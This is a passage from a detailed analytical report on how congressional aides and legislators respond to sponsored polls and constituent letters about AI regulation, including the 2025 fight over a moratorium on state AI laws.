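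More than 80% of these aides called constituents' opinions or messages extremely or very important to the advice they gave. To test how well the aides knew those opinions, the researchers asked them to estimate what percentage of people in the member's district or state would agree with each of five policies: background checks on gun sales, limits on carbon dioxide, repeal of the Affordable Care Act (President Obama's health insurance law), infrastructure spending and a higher minimum wage. The researchers compared the guesses with estimates of actual opinion, most of them from a national survey of about 50,000 people. They estimated opinion in each district by combining the survey answers of different groups of people with the number of people from each group living there.

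About 91% of aides underestimated support for background checks, and 78% underestimated support for carbon limits. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the health law, and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it. The district estimates can themselves be off by up to about seven points, but 72% of aides' guesses on carbon limits were off by more than that.

The aides had worked in Congress for nine years on average, but experience did not make their estimates more accurate. Republican aides in competitive seats judged opinion on background checks slightly better than those in safe seats, though even aides who expected a two-point win were off by about 43 points.

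Aides' wrong guesses about voters' opinions were linked to the aides' own views and to their reliance on business and conservative groups for information. Aides tended to assume that voters agreed with them, and the estimates of those who supported a policy differed from the estimates of those who opposed it by 17 points on infrastructure and 36 points on guns. The link with business and conservative groups is only a correlation, and most of the business groups in the study were also conservative, so the researchers could not separate the two. *Elites misperceive the public*, a Niskanen Center interview with the researcher Alex Furnas about newer work, supports the finding that people project their own views onto the public, but gives less support to the idea that officials generally think the public is more conservative than it is.

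Nobody appears to have asked congressional aides to guess how many of their voters want AI regulated. If aides assume voters share their own views on this issue too, an aide who favours regulation already expects voters to agree, so a poll gives that aide little more than a number to quote. An aide who opposes regulation would learn more from the poll but would also be more inclined to doubt it.

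The closest available survey of officials' own views on AI covers local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. If the views of members of Congress and their staff changed in the same way, a poll showing that most people want some regulation would surprise few of them by 2025. But local officials don't vote on federal bills, and most of those surveyed did not expect to make any decisions about AI in the next few years.

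### What legislators did with opinion data

A House office cannot afford to poll its own district regularly, so Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues assumed that staff use polls from interest groups, along with constituents' letters, town halls and local news. They did not measure how often. In follow-up interviews with 18 of the aides in 2017, they found that offices consistently logged calls and letters in a database. Some aides also mentioned polling, among other methods. An office that routinely counts letters may therefore have no routine for handling an advocate's poll.

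Butler and Nickerson, in *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, tested how legislators respond to good local data. They surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special legislative session in summer 2008, then gave a randomly chosen half of the legislature the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote with their constituents than the half who received nothing. Because the recipients were chosen at random, the difference is good evidence that the results changed votes.

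However, legislators talk to each other, so some who received nothing may have heard the results from a colleague. That would make the two groups more alike and hide part of the effect. Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalysed the experiment to allow for this and estimated a total effect nearly twice as large. He later found a coding error that made two of the figures incorrect and published a correction (Coppock 2016). The larger estimate is a weak basis for any claim, but the original experiment does not depend on it.

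In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2020) reported much less encouraging results from two larger experiments. They invited 2,346 state legislators to use an online dashboard showing opinion in their districts. Only 11% opened it in the first experiment and 2.3% in the second. Those who did were no better afterwards at judging what their constituents thought.

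Kalla's dissertation describes an earlier version of the first experiment in more detail. Legislators in 32 states could see results on four of eight issues, chosen at random. Some saw figures for their own district, while others saw only figures for large regions of the country, which would tell a state legislator very little. The researchers sent three rounds of emails and also telephoned. They told legislators that the data came from a large survey with government science funding and that no party or interest group was involved. None of the replies questioned the data's credibility.

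Democrats were more likely than Republicans to open the dashboard (14% against 8%), as were legislators from richer districts. Two weeks after the last invitation, an academic with no visible connection to the project surveyed the legislators. On a scale where 0 is a perfect guess, their average error in guessing constituents' opinions was 0.18 on issues where they had seen district figures, 0.16 where they had seen regional figures, and 0.18 where they had seen nothing. Two-thirds of the legislators in the survey had said that, if given polling, they would be more inclined to follow their constituents' views than to try to change them.

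That result is uncertain because only 22% of those who opened the dashboard answered the survey, or about 57 people based on the published percentages. The researchers calculated that they could reliably detect an improvement only if it cut the error by about 40%, so they could have missed a modest benefit. The 11% figure is much more reliable because the researchers could see who had logged in.

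| | New Mexico experiment | Dashboard experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | one-time tax rebate | eight national issues, including guns, abortion and health insurance |
| Vote | in a special session that summer | hypothetical |
| Source of district figures | survey of the state's residents | estimates from a national survey |
| Delivery | researchers gave legislators the results | legislators had to log in to see them |
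| Measure of success | actual votes | legislators' answers to a survey |
| Outcome | recipients voted with constituents much more often | few looked, and those who did guessed no better |

Trust in the source cannot explain the disagreement, since both teams were academics with no stake in the policies. The subject and the timing probably matter more. Few legislators probably had a fixed position on a one-time rebate, and they had to vote on it soon. Most had taken a side on abortion or guns long before, and no upcoming vote gave them a reason to look at the figures. How the researchers delivered the data must also explain some of the gap, because legislators can read a page of results without finding a password. The two studies also measured different things. A legislator in New Mexico could have voted with the district because the survey gave them a good excuse to, without getting any better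 at guessing public opinion.

Most of these conditions favoured the polls on the moratorium over the polls on superintelligence. In June 2025 senators were considering a specific proposal on a subject that few had ever campaigned on. Common Sense Media's interviews ended on the day the House passed the moratorium, too late for that vote but in time for the Senate's. The Future of Life Institute's survey on superintelligence was not tied to a bill, so even an office that accepted all its results had nothing specific to act on.

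The comparison with New Mexico has limits. Legislators there got figures for their own districts from researchers who did not care how they voted, while senators in 2025 had neither figures for their own states nor a disinterested source. The moratorium was also part of the president's budget bill, so party leaders had reasons to defend it that were unrelated to AI. State legislators also have fewer staff than members of Congress, and an aide may spot problems in a poll that a busy legislator would miss.

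### How much does the sponsor count against a poll?

None of these researchers gave aides the same poll under different sponsors' names, so we don't know how much an interested sponsor lowers aides' trust in a poll. In the nearest test, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues asked each aide to imagine that the office had received letters about a bill, and varied who had written them. They then asked how representative the letters were of constituents' opinions. The share of aides who answered "very" or "somewhat" was 62% for letters from employees of a large local company, 34% for letters from ordinary constituents, and 29% for letters from members of a nonprofit citizens' group.

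Each version went to between 17 and 36 aides, so the five-point gap between the last two groups is not meaningful. The gap between company employees and members of a nonprofit is much harder to attribute to chance. More than a third of aides called the nonprofit members' letters "not at all" representative, compared with around a tenth for letters from ordinary constituents. Aides apparently suspected that an organised group spoke only for itself, but did not suspect the same of employees, even though their company might have asked them to write.

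If aides judge polls the way they judge letters, a trade association such as TechNet would have an advantage over the AI Policy Institute or Demand Progress with an equally good survey. That is speculative, because employees live and vote in the district and a national trade association's poll has no such connection. Polls also have an advantage over letters that should help advocates. People choose to write letters, so an aide is right to doubt that they resemble everyone else, but a pollster's sampling and weighting largely deal with that problem. An aide who doubts a sponsored poll for the same reason is questioning the sample when the wording deserves more attention.

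Relationships may matter as well as reputation. The same survey included an experiment that let aides report donor influence without revealing their individual answers. Half counted how many of four kinds of people, such as a business representative or an aide from the other party, had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year. The other half counted from the same list plus "a group that provided campaign contributions to my Member." The averages were 2.84 and 3.30, implying that about 45% of aides would have counted the contributors. With so few respondents, the true share could be anywhere from none to nearly all, so the experiment can suggest that donors shape aides' thinking but cannot show how often.

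### Four ways to earn an aide's trust

An advocacy group can give congressional aides reasons to trust a poll it paid for. It can publish the exact questions, hire a pollster whose usual clients are on the other side, poll the member's own state or district, or cite a neutral survey with a similar result. The groups that sponsored polls in 2025 did some of this.

Publishing the questions is the easiest step, and TechNet, Demand Progress and the Institute for Family Studies all did it. Common Sense Media's release left out the exact wording of its direct question on the moratorium, which an aide would most want to see. Anyone who opened TechNet's questionnaire could see how it reached 76%, but congressional staff may not open it. Nine in ten state legislators did not open a dashboard about their own districts, and a busy aide has even less reason to open a national poll's questionnaire. Publishing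 the wording probably does more good indirectly, because opponents and reporters will read it and tell the aide what they find.

Common Sense Media went further by hiring Echelon Insights, a firm co-founded by a Republican pollster. The firm has little to gain from exaggerating Republican opposition to a Republican proposal, so its finding that Republicans leaned against the moratorium is somewhat more credible. But a firm's reputation is much better evidence of sound interviewing and weighting than of fair questions. Echelon's polling included a loaded statement about states on the sidelines, and Morning Consult found opposite majorities in polls for TechNet and the Tech Oversight Project.

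A sponsor that argues against its own allies may be more persuasive than a pollster from the other party. The Institute for Family Studies risked annoying its Republican allies when it published polls against their attempts to block state AI laws, although its views on children and technology meant it was not neutral.

Local polling is the hardest condition to meet. Bryson Gillette polled 2,000 adults, an average of fewer than five for each of the 435 House districts, and Echelon polled 1,022 voters, an average of just over two. Interviewing 400 people in every district, for a margin of error of about five points, would take 174,000 interviews. Even the AI Policy Institute, which polled toss-up House districts, gave only a combined figure.

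An aide can still infer something about a district from a national poll, depending on the subject. In the estimates that Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues used, support for infrastructure spending, which both parties have tended to back, ranged only from 72% to 86% across districts, while support for a higher minimum wage, which divides the parties, ranged from 57% to 90%. AI safety rules seem more like infrastructure, since large majorities of both parties backed them in Gallup's survey. A district with a majority against them would be surprising.

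The inference also holds for the moratorium, though the case is closer. In the June poll for the Institute for Family Studies, Trump voters opposed it by about two to one, with a third unsure, so even a district made up entirely of Trump voters would have had more opponents than supporters. A Republican aide could reasonably conclude that the moratorium was not popular in the district, but also that many voters there were undecided, which is a good reason not to worry about it.

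To gauge the public's general caution about AI, an aide could rely on Gallup, Quinnipiac and Fox News and ignore the sponsored polls. Those three do not settle how people felt about the moratorium, but an aide could compare the polls from four sponsors with different politics, all of which favoured the states. Their agreement is weaker evidence than a neutral poll because all four sponsors opposed preemption, though their differences make it unlikely that they shared any other bias. TechNet's poll found a majority for a single national policy, but no poll from outside the industry supported that result.

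### What advocates report from their meetings

There is almost no direct evidence of how congressional staff received the AI polls. The public record includes advocates' accounts of their own meetings and at least one news report about whom staff were meeting, but no aide's account of what an office did with one of these polls. Everything above about how aides would judge the polls is therefore inferred from studies of other issues, such as guns, health insurance and a tax rebate.

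The most detailed account is self-reported and comes from Britain. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, describes meeting more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. She also held eight meetings with staff alone. Just over a third of the parliamentarians were in the House of Commons, a similar share were in the House of Lords, and the rest were in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

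She used polls to show that the public cared about AI. To show that AI was dangerous, she began instead with the list of scientists and company chiefs who had signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk, because she felt that an adviser from a campaign group lacked the authority to make the case alone. In effect, she was allowing for the suspicion that the letter experiment found among congressional aides. She cited a YouGov poll commissioned by ControlAI, in which 79% of respondents supported a British AI regulator and 87% wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. She reports that some policymakers were "more poll-sensitive than others" and that the poll was "generally well received". She sometimes also cited the AI Policy Institute's American polls, which did not measure British opinion.

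García Martínez warns that parliamentarians and their staff are usually polite and seldom tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time. A description such as "generally well received" is therefore weak evidence. She prefers to count lawmakers' actions, such as introducing a colleague or hosting an event, and reports that one in three of the lawmakers she met publicly supported ControlAI's campaign. But those lawmakers also saw expert statements and press articles, and no comparison group got the same briefing without the poll, so the figure doesn't establish whether the poll contributed.

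Her account also suggests that a poll can persuade people who know little about AI that voters are worried, without giving them any reason to think the voters are right. She estimates that 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly through occasional use of chatbots, and one staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes".

ControlAI's work in the United States is less well documented. The group counts more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and staff since mid-2025 but does not describe how they responded to polling. An advocate's materials show how campaigners use polls in such meetings. Torres (2026) publishes documents for citizens who meet American legislators, made with resources from ControlAI and the campaign group PauseAI. They include a one-page *Meeting Cheat Sheet* for the advocate's own use, which places public support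 in the middle of a 30-minute meeting, after the experts and the explanation of the technology. The sheet also calls staff the best people on whom to test new arguments, because they are candid about what works. This seems at odds with García Martínez's warning about politeness, although the sheet credits its lessons to her and ControlAI. It describes more than 140 briefings as "congressional" but repeats her one-in-three result, which came from British lawmakers, so an American advocate who relies on it may mostly be learning how British lawmakers behave.

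The statistics on the sheet are another problem. The first is Gallup's finding that 97% agree AI needs rules. Quoting Gallup is a good way to avoid the sponsor discount, but that figure does not measure support for a law. The second, "64% support", appears beside a request that the government use its national security powers to prohibit superintelligence. The sheet gives no source, but the number matches the Future of Life Institute's combined figure, and fewer than half of the people counted in that figure wanted a permanent ban. The institute's published results include no question about national security powers. An aide who asked for the survey would quickly discover this and have good reason to doubt the advocate's other claims.

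Campaigners also compete with the industry for staffers' time. Shaw (2026) reports in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that the ITI Institute, a technology industry non-profit, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, Texas, where they met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies that were lobbying Congress to override state AI laws. The group included aides to the co-chairs of the House Democrats' task force on AI and to a key subcommittee. Shaw does not show that the trip changed anyone's mind. But if the 2016 pattern holds for AI, aides who rely heavily on companies for information are more likely to misjudge what their voters want, and campaigners would have more to correct when they hand over a poll in a 30-minute meeting.

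## Did calls and letters add pressure beyond the survey numbers?

A poll estimates what a whole population would answer if asked, while a call or letter shows that one constituent cared enough to contact a congressional office. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, argues that contacts are potentially powerful because they show how committed a person is to an issue. Sponsors of the AI polls had little evidence of commitment, which letters could in theory provide.

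People who contact Congress are not typical voters, though. *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, Neblo's (2025) testimony to the House on 12 December 2025, draws on a survey of 1,001 adults that the Institute for Democratic Engagement and Accountability (2025) at Ohio State University designed with a House subcommittee. In the survey, 22% of adults said they had contacted their member of Congress in the past year. Neblo thinks the true share is about one in seven, because people overstate their civic activity and active citizens are more likely to answer such surveys. Democrats reported more contact (25%) than Republicans (19%), and graduates reported more than non-graduates.

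### What happens to a message

Most offices handle a message in roughly the same order. Staff first check the sender's address, because an office serves its own constituents. Many state legislative offices throw away messages from anyone else, according to Faunalytics' *Communicating With U.S. Legislators*. Interns and junior staff then log the message in a database, grouped with similar messages under an issue heading, and assign it to someone for a reply.

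That person, often a legislative correspondent, looks for a reply the office has already approved on the subject. If one exists, the constituent gets it after a quick sign-off. If not, the correspondent drafts a new one, which the legislative director and chief of staff almost always need to approve. In about four in ten offices, the member also approves new replies. The first few letters on an unfamiliar subject can therefore get more senior attention than the next few hundred, because the office has to decide on a position to answer them. In 2025 many offices probably had no approved reply on superintelligence.

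Congressional staff summarise constituent mail for their colleagues. In a 2015 study of these reports, two-thirds of offices compiled one every week and 8% never compiled one. Half of offices sent the report to the member, and 78% sent it to the chief of staff. About half listed only the top issues, usually three or five, and a third listed every issue with the number of contacts. Only 11% counted writers for and against separately. A quarter quoted some constituents, for instance because a letter was unusual or because staff needed advice on how to answer it.

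Abernathy points out in *Managing constituent correspondence* that what an office can learn from its mail depends on how the office organises it. The heading "artificial intelligence" can cover very different worries. In *my letter to my representatives on super ai*, April, a constituent in Portland, began by separating the danger of superintelligence from complaints about scams and lost artists' jobs, which April guessed were most of what the local representatives heard about AI. If staff file both under one heading, the weekly report may show a chief of staff only that, say, 40 people wrote about AI.

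### The 2025 campaigns by their own counts

ControlAI has the largest published total of messages to lawmakers. Its online tools let people email, call or post a letter to their representatives in one to three minutes, according to its *How You Can Help* page, and the group will print and post letters for Americans. A summary of its impact report (Andrea, 2026) counts more than 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers from more than 30,000 people between December 2024 and January 2026. A later ControlAI page gives more than 195,000 messages to "elected officials", without dividing them by country.

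Demand Progress reported on 5 December 2025 that its campaign against blocking state AI laws had driven more than 61,000 "petition actions" to Congress. It did not define an action, so the total may include both signatures and emails, and may count some people more than once.

Other groups offered tools without publishing a total alongside them. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the 2023 statement on extinction risk, put up a web form for contacting federal and state officials. According to the center's *Reach Your Officials About AI*, the user enters an address and ticks the issues that matter most, and the site drafts a matching email that the user can edit before the site sends it. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, had a template letter. April used it, keeping the request for an international ban word for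 word and rewriting the rest. During the fight over the moratorium, volunteers also circulated scripts for calls and emails to senators.

Almost all of these messages are what Brookings' *Citizen engagement in 2017* (2017) calls facilitated advocacy, in which an organisation prompts its supporters to write. Spontaneous surges are much rarer. Prompted messages still come from real constituents, but their number depends heavily on the size of the organisation's mailing list and how often it asks.

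### How many messages reached each office

ControlAI's totals of 160,000 messages and 30,000 people average about 5.3 messages per person. An American who contacts their representative and both senators sends three messages at a time, and a British voter has only one MP, so many of the 30,000 must have written more than once. The 160,000 messages therefore represent the opinions of 30,000 people.

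ControlAI does not say what share of the messages came from Americans. lgonza, who co-wrote a review of the group's British work, reports that about a quarter of its mailing list is in Britain and the rest in the United States. If the messages divided the same way, about 120,000 went to Americans' representatives. If all of those went to Congress, the 535 voting members received an average of about 224 each.

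That average hides a large difference between the two chambers. If each person who wrote contacted one representative and two senators each time, a third of the messages went to 435 House members and two-thirds went to 100 senators. The table is also based on the assumption that writers were spread across the states in proportion to population.

| Recipient | Messages over 14 months | Messages per week |
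|---|---|---|
| Average member of Congress | 224 | 3.7 |
| Average House member | 92 | 1.5 |
| Average senator | 800 | 13 |
| Senator from California | about 4,800 | 78 |
| Senator from Wyoming | about 70 | 1 |

The American share could be higher. According to lgonza, British subscribers sent just over 10,000 emails. If those were all the British messages, about 150,000 were American, and the average House member would have received 115 instead of 92. These figures would be lower if some messages went to state legislators.

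For comparison, *Legislative Correspondence Management Practices* (Abernathy, 2015) surveyed staff in 107 House offices. *Writing Your Representatives*, an online essay that recommends letter campaigns, cites Abernathy's work for a typical volume of 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013 and guesses that the figure is now nearer 3,000. At any of these volumes, ControlAI's messages were well under 1% of an average House member's mail, and no office would rank an issue with one or two letters a week among its top five.

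The weekly average is also misleading, because messages arrive in bursts after a campaign emails its supporters. If all 92 had reached a House member in one week, they might well have appeared in that week's report. ControlAI does not publish its counts by week or by district, so we can't tell whether any office received such a burst. The same uncertainty applies to Demand Progress's 61,000 actions, which average 114 per member of Congress if each reached one office.

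ControlAI's writers were also few compared with the more than 30 million people, or one in seven eligible voters, who contact Congress each year. If three-quarters of its 30,000 writers were American, they numbered about 22,500, or an average of 52 per House district.

### What staff say would get their attention

The Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that advises congressional offices, has for years asked staff what influences undecided members. Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Congressional Management Foundation Resources* reports that 70% of staff said fewer than 50 personalised emails would get their office's attention. Only 16% said that fewer than 50 form emails, which a campaign writes and many constituents send with little or no change, would make the office consider the request.

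By that standard, most offices would notice if fifty people in one district each wrote their own letter in the same week. The average House member received 92 messages from ControlAI supporters, which would be enough to be noticed if they arrived together and staff saw them as personal. Over 14 months, they average six or seven a month.

Staff probably wouldn't take form emails as personal. These make up 70% to 90% of constituents' messages, according to the Congressional Management Foundation's *Advocacy Organizations Are Focusing on Ease and Efficiency When Lobbying Congress*, so staff have plenty of practice spotting them. Letters that software writes to suit the sender's chosen issues are harder to classify, because they differ from one another even though the constituent may have only ticked a box. Neblo warned that easy digital channels can make a message seem less authentic to staff,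 but he based this on earlier research, and his own survey questioned the public, not staff.

The foundation's figures make form mail look almost useless, but some of them exaggerate the contrast with individualised emails. Only 3% of staff said that mass email campaigns have "a lot" of influence on an undecided lawmaker. Justice Roundtable, an advocacy coalition, reposted the foundation's finding that 92% thought individualised emails would have influence, but that figure combines "some" influence with "a lot", so it isn't directly comparable with the 3%.

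Staff may also overstate constituents' influence when they answer such surveys. In the Congressional Management Foundation's *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (2017), 94% of staff surveyed in 2015 said that visits from constituents would have at least some influence, and few aides would want to tell a researcher that they had none. The report's sponsors included a society of association executives, whose members organise such visits, and Broadnet, a company that runs telephone town halls.

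### Do messages change votes?

Two experiments avoid that problem by looking at what legislators did. The first, which Bergan published in 2009, took place during a New Hampshire coalition's campaign for smoke-free workplaces. Magee (2020), in *Experiments in Advocacy*, explains that Bergan randomly assigned 120 state legislators to receive supporters' emails or not, and software directed the emails only to the first group. Bergan (2023), in *Contacting your legislator?*, estimates that the emails raised support by 20 percentage points on two critical votes. If the groups were of equal size, that is about 12 of the 60 legislators assigned to receive the emails.

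Each legislator received only about three emails on average, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, but a New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people. The original paper does not specify whether supporters wrote the emails themselves, but most were probably form letters, according to the essay. If so, the result is evidence against the view that form mail never works.

The second experiment, in Michigan in 2011, used telephone calls. A school health coalition wanted a law requiring public schools to adopt policies against bullying. Bergan and Cole (2014), in *Call Your Legislator*, randomly divided the state's 148 legislators into a group that would get no calls and groups with targets of 22, 33 and 65 calls over two weeks. A consulting firm phoned constituents, described the bill and asked whether they would tell their legislator to support it. The firm then put those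 who agreed through to the legislator's office.

Legislators in the groups meant to receive calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. Those with a target of 65 calls were no more likely to support it than those with a target of 22, but each group probably had fewer than 40 members, too few to rule out a modest difference. Still, the pattern makes sense if state legislators seldom hear from voters about a minor bill, so that they learn something from a few calls and little more from additional ones.

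Neither result transfers directly to Congress. At the same ratio of messages to constituents, it would take about 760 emails to a House member, who represents about 760,000 people, to match New Hampshire. Matching 22 calls to a member of Michigan's lower house, who represents about 90,000 people, would take about 190. ControlAI's estimated 92 messages per House member fall short of both, and they were spread over 14 months, while Michigan's calls came within two weeks. The ratio is only a rough guide, since an office may react to the absolute number of messages or to their share of the week's mail.

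Bergan adds that bullying was a low-profile issue and the parties had not taken clear positions on it, and expects smaller effects on publicised, polarising issues. Letters against the moratorium concerned a real vote, as the experimental messages did, but the president and his party supported the moratorium. Letters and polls on superintelligence concerned no particular vote, so an office could send a sympathetic reply to a letter and do nothing else.

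Other evidence suggests that large volumes can backfire. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* (2017) notes that a campaign can now generate 10,000 emails for about the cost of 100, so the number of emails reveals little about how much anyone cares. In a survey of state legislators, the volume of messages made no difference to their response on high-profile issues, and a larger volume made it worse on low-profile ones. This is fairly consistent with the Michigan experiment, where a few calls helped but more did not, because the survey's warning applies to volume.

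*Writing Your Representatives* tries to estimate the effect of messages on Congress by extrapolating from the experiments. Its model gives 19,000 messages a 1% chance of changing the outcome of a vote. On that basis, 120,000 messages about a single bill would have roughly a 6% chance. The author admits that the estimate rests on many assumptions, and its evidence comes from only two bills in two states. The model also assumes that people write their own letters, and it fits ControlAI's messages poorly because they did not concern a single vote.

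### What ControlAI's emails achieved in Britain

ControlAI's British campaign comes closest to a measured result, because supporters had to sign a statement. A review by lgonza and a co-author compares it with eight other British campaigns. Both writers disclose a conflict of interest, because they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff helped found, and ControlAI commented on their draft.

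By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed. British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails, and the reviewers credit those emails with about 5 to 10 of the 125 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. They say the emails, most of which were sent after the middle of 2025, do not explain the bulk of the recruitment. Most of it came from about three full-time advisers, who held more than 160 meetings. Nearly half of the politicians they met who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting.

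The estimate covers only direct effects. A member who had received 15 emails on superintelligence might have accepted a meeting more readily, and the reviewers would then have credited the meeting rather than the emails. The result is also not contrary to ControlAI's interests, since the group asks donors to fund briefings by its own staff.

At the British rate, 120,000 American messages would produce 60 to 120 supporters in Congress. ControlAI's page on its American work lists briefings and messages but no number of supporters, so it gives no evidence of support on that scale. The British request was also easier to grant, because signing a statement commits a politician to less than sponsoring a bill.

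Constituents' letters have achieved much more in Britain when far more people wrote. In Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, which began in 2005, around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, or about 310 per MP. According to the reviewers, 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion, and the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch. The letters were not solely responsible, since more than 100 organisations were allied with the campaign and the public already accepted that climate change was a problem.

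Greenpeace's 2023 Climate Vote campaign shows how hard it is to get supporters to write. It collected 223,737 pledges from voters but only 10,315 emails to candidates, about one for every 22 pledges. Pledging takes more effort than answering a pollster, so the share of poll respondents who would write about AI is probably much smaller.

### Whether polls and letters strengthen each other

In principle, polls and letters make each other harder to dismiss. An aide can dismiss 50 letters as the work of a few activists, but not so easily if a sound poll shows that most voters agree with them. If the aide dismisses the poll by arguing that nobody votes on AI, the 50 letters are some evidence against that.

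Demand Progress reported its 61,000 petition actions alongside the Tavern poll results in its 5 December release. The petition does not prove that the majority in the poll felt strongly, though readers could easily take it that way. Even if each action came from a different person, there would be about one petitioner for every 2,500 Americans who voted in 2024, and the poll did not ask respondents whether they would contact Congress.

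Receiving few letters can also make a poll less persuasive. An aide who hears that 64% of Americans would stop or delay superhuman AI, but sees only one or two letters a week about it, may conclude that hardly any of them care. Campaigners can respond with Neblo's survey, in which more than 40% of people who had not contacted their member thought that members did not care about their concerns, and more than 47% found contacting them too difficult or time-consuming. Silence may therefore reflect discouragement more than indifference. However, this is true of every issue, so it does not show that AI deserves more attention than the subjects people do write about.

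Some campaigners coach constituents to quote poll results in meetings with legislators, as Torres's materials do. An experiment by Bergan, Hillary Shulman and Dustin Carnahan offers some support for the tactic. They showed local elected officials an email for or against a higher minimum wage. Officials who disagreed with the writer gave lower ratings on every measure, including how well the writer understood the issue and represented the community. Officials thought the writer understood the issue better when the email summarised and cited a study. Claiming to have read a lot about the issue helped less.

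The researchers tested a study on wages, not a poll, and measured officials' opinions of the writer rather than their votes. A poll of the official's own constituents might help more, since it bears directly on whether the writer is representative. But if dozens of visitors repeat a national figure in the same words, it could backfire by making them look like part of a campaign.

The source of the information may matter more than the person who delivers it. *Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2024) reports four experiments in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. A non-partisan legislative staffer influenced legislators more than a passionate public advocate or professional lobbyists did. This is another reason for constituents to quote neutral polls.

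Constituents do have an advantage in getting meetings. Magee describes an experiment in which 69 congressional schedulers and senior staff filled in a mock diary. They favoured requests from constituents and gave no significant advantage to people linked to political action committees, which raise money for candidates. In a later field experiment, an advocacy group requested meetings with 191 congressional offices. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when the request described the visitors as donors rather than just as constituents. A volunteer with a poll can probably get a meeting, but is likely to meet a more junior person than a donor would.

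Nobody appears to have tested polls and letters together. Butler and Nickerson gave legislators only opinion data, while Bergan arranged only letters and calls. ControlAI could run most of this experiment. It could ask its subscribers in a randomly chosen half of House districts to write to their representatives in the same week, send district polling to half of the offices in those districts and half of the offices in the rest, and record which members then took a public position.

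## Did the polls change what Congress did?

Congress twice considered blocking state AI laws in 2025 and twice dropped the idea, on 1 July and in early December. Both times, poll sponsors had recently published results showing public opposition to it. But governors, state attorneys general, child-safety groups and several Republican senators were pushing for the same outcome at the same time, and on 11 December the president acted against state AI laws without Congress.

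| Date in 2025 | Congress and the president | Polls, letters and campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | The House passes the moratorium in the budget bill | Echelon finishes interviewing for Common Sense Media |
| 29 May | The Senate has the bill | Common Sense Media publishes its poll |
| June | The Senate Commerce Committee ties the moratorium to federal money | Morning Consult polls for TechNet, and YouGov for the Institute for Family Studies |
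| 27 June | | Seventeen Republican governors ask congressional leaders to remove it |
| 1 July | The Senate removes it by 99 votes to 1 | |
| 17–18 November | House Republican leaders consider the defence bill, and Trump endorses the plan | |
| 21 November | | The Institute for Family Studies publishes a new poll |
| 22–25 November | | Morning Consult polls for TechNet, and Tavern for Demand Progress. State attorneys general write to congressional leaders |
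| 2 December | House leaders give up on the defence bill | |
| 5 December | | Demand Progress publishes its poll. Child-safety groups write to Trump |
| 11 December | Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws | |
| 18 December | | FabrizioWard sends Republicans a memo |

### How the Senate came to vote 99 to 1

The House vote shows nothing about the polls' influence, because no sponsor had published a poll on the moratorium before it. Common Sense Media released Echelon's results a week later, according to *New poll finds widespread bipartisan support among Americans for commonsense AI laws* (2025). The House also held no floor vote on the moratorium alone. It was part of a bill that carried much of the president's agenda, so a Republican who disliked the moratorium had to accept it or oppose the whole bill.

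Senators could vote on the proposed pause on state AI laws separately from the rest of the budget bill. Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass the Senate with a simple majority but excludes provisions without a real connection to the budget. To create that connection, the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, tied the pause to federal money. Under the revised offer, described in the committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, only states that took a share of a new $500 million AI fund would have to stop enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The committee set aside $25 million of the fund for negotiating bulk contracts. If all fifty states had split the rest equally, each would have received $9.5 million, and California would probably not have given up enforcing its AI laws for that amount.

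None of that summer's three polls described this offer. Echelon, for example, had asked respondents about a flat ban, so a senator who supported the revision could reasonably have said that voters had rejected a different proposal.

The revision still failed after a compromise between two Republican senators collapsed. On 29 June, Marsha Blackburn agreed with Cruz to shorten the pause to five years and exempt some state laws on children's safety and on people's voices and likenesses. Her state, Tennessee, protects musicians against AI copies of their voices. She withdrew from the deal the next day. Early on 1 July, the Senate adopted her amendment to remove the provision, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

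Cruz also voted to remove the provision, so the 99 votes do not mean that 99 senators opposed it. Once Blackburn had abandoned the deal, voting to keep the provision could not save it and would have been awkward to defend to voters at home. The polls may help explain the wide margin, since they showed senators that removal was the safer vote. They explain less well why the deal collapsed, because that depended on Blackburn's view of compromise terms that no pollster had tested.

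### The defence bill and the executive order

The second attempt to preempt state AI laws moved faster. According to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), reporters learned on 17 November that House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the annual defence bill, and Trump backed it on his social network the next day. Within four days the Institute for Family Studies had published a YouGov poll against it, in a press release that named Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, and his plan. Nearly three dozen attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders on 25 November. On 2 December Scalise told reporters that Republicans would look for another bill for preemption.

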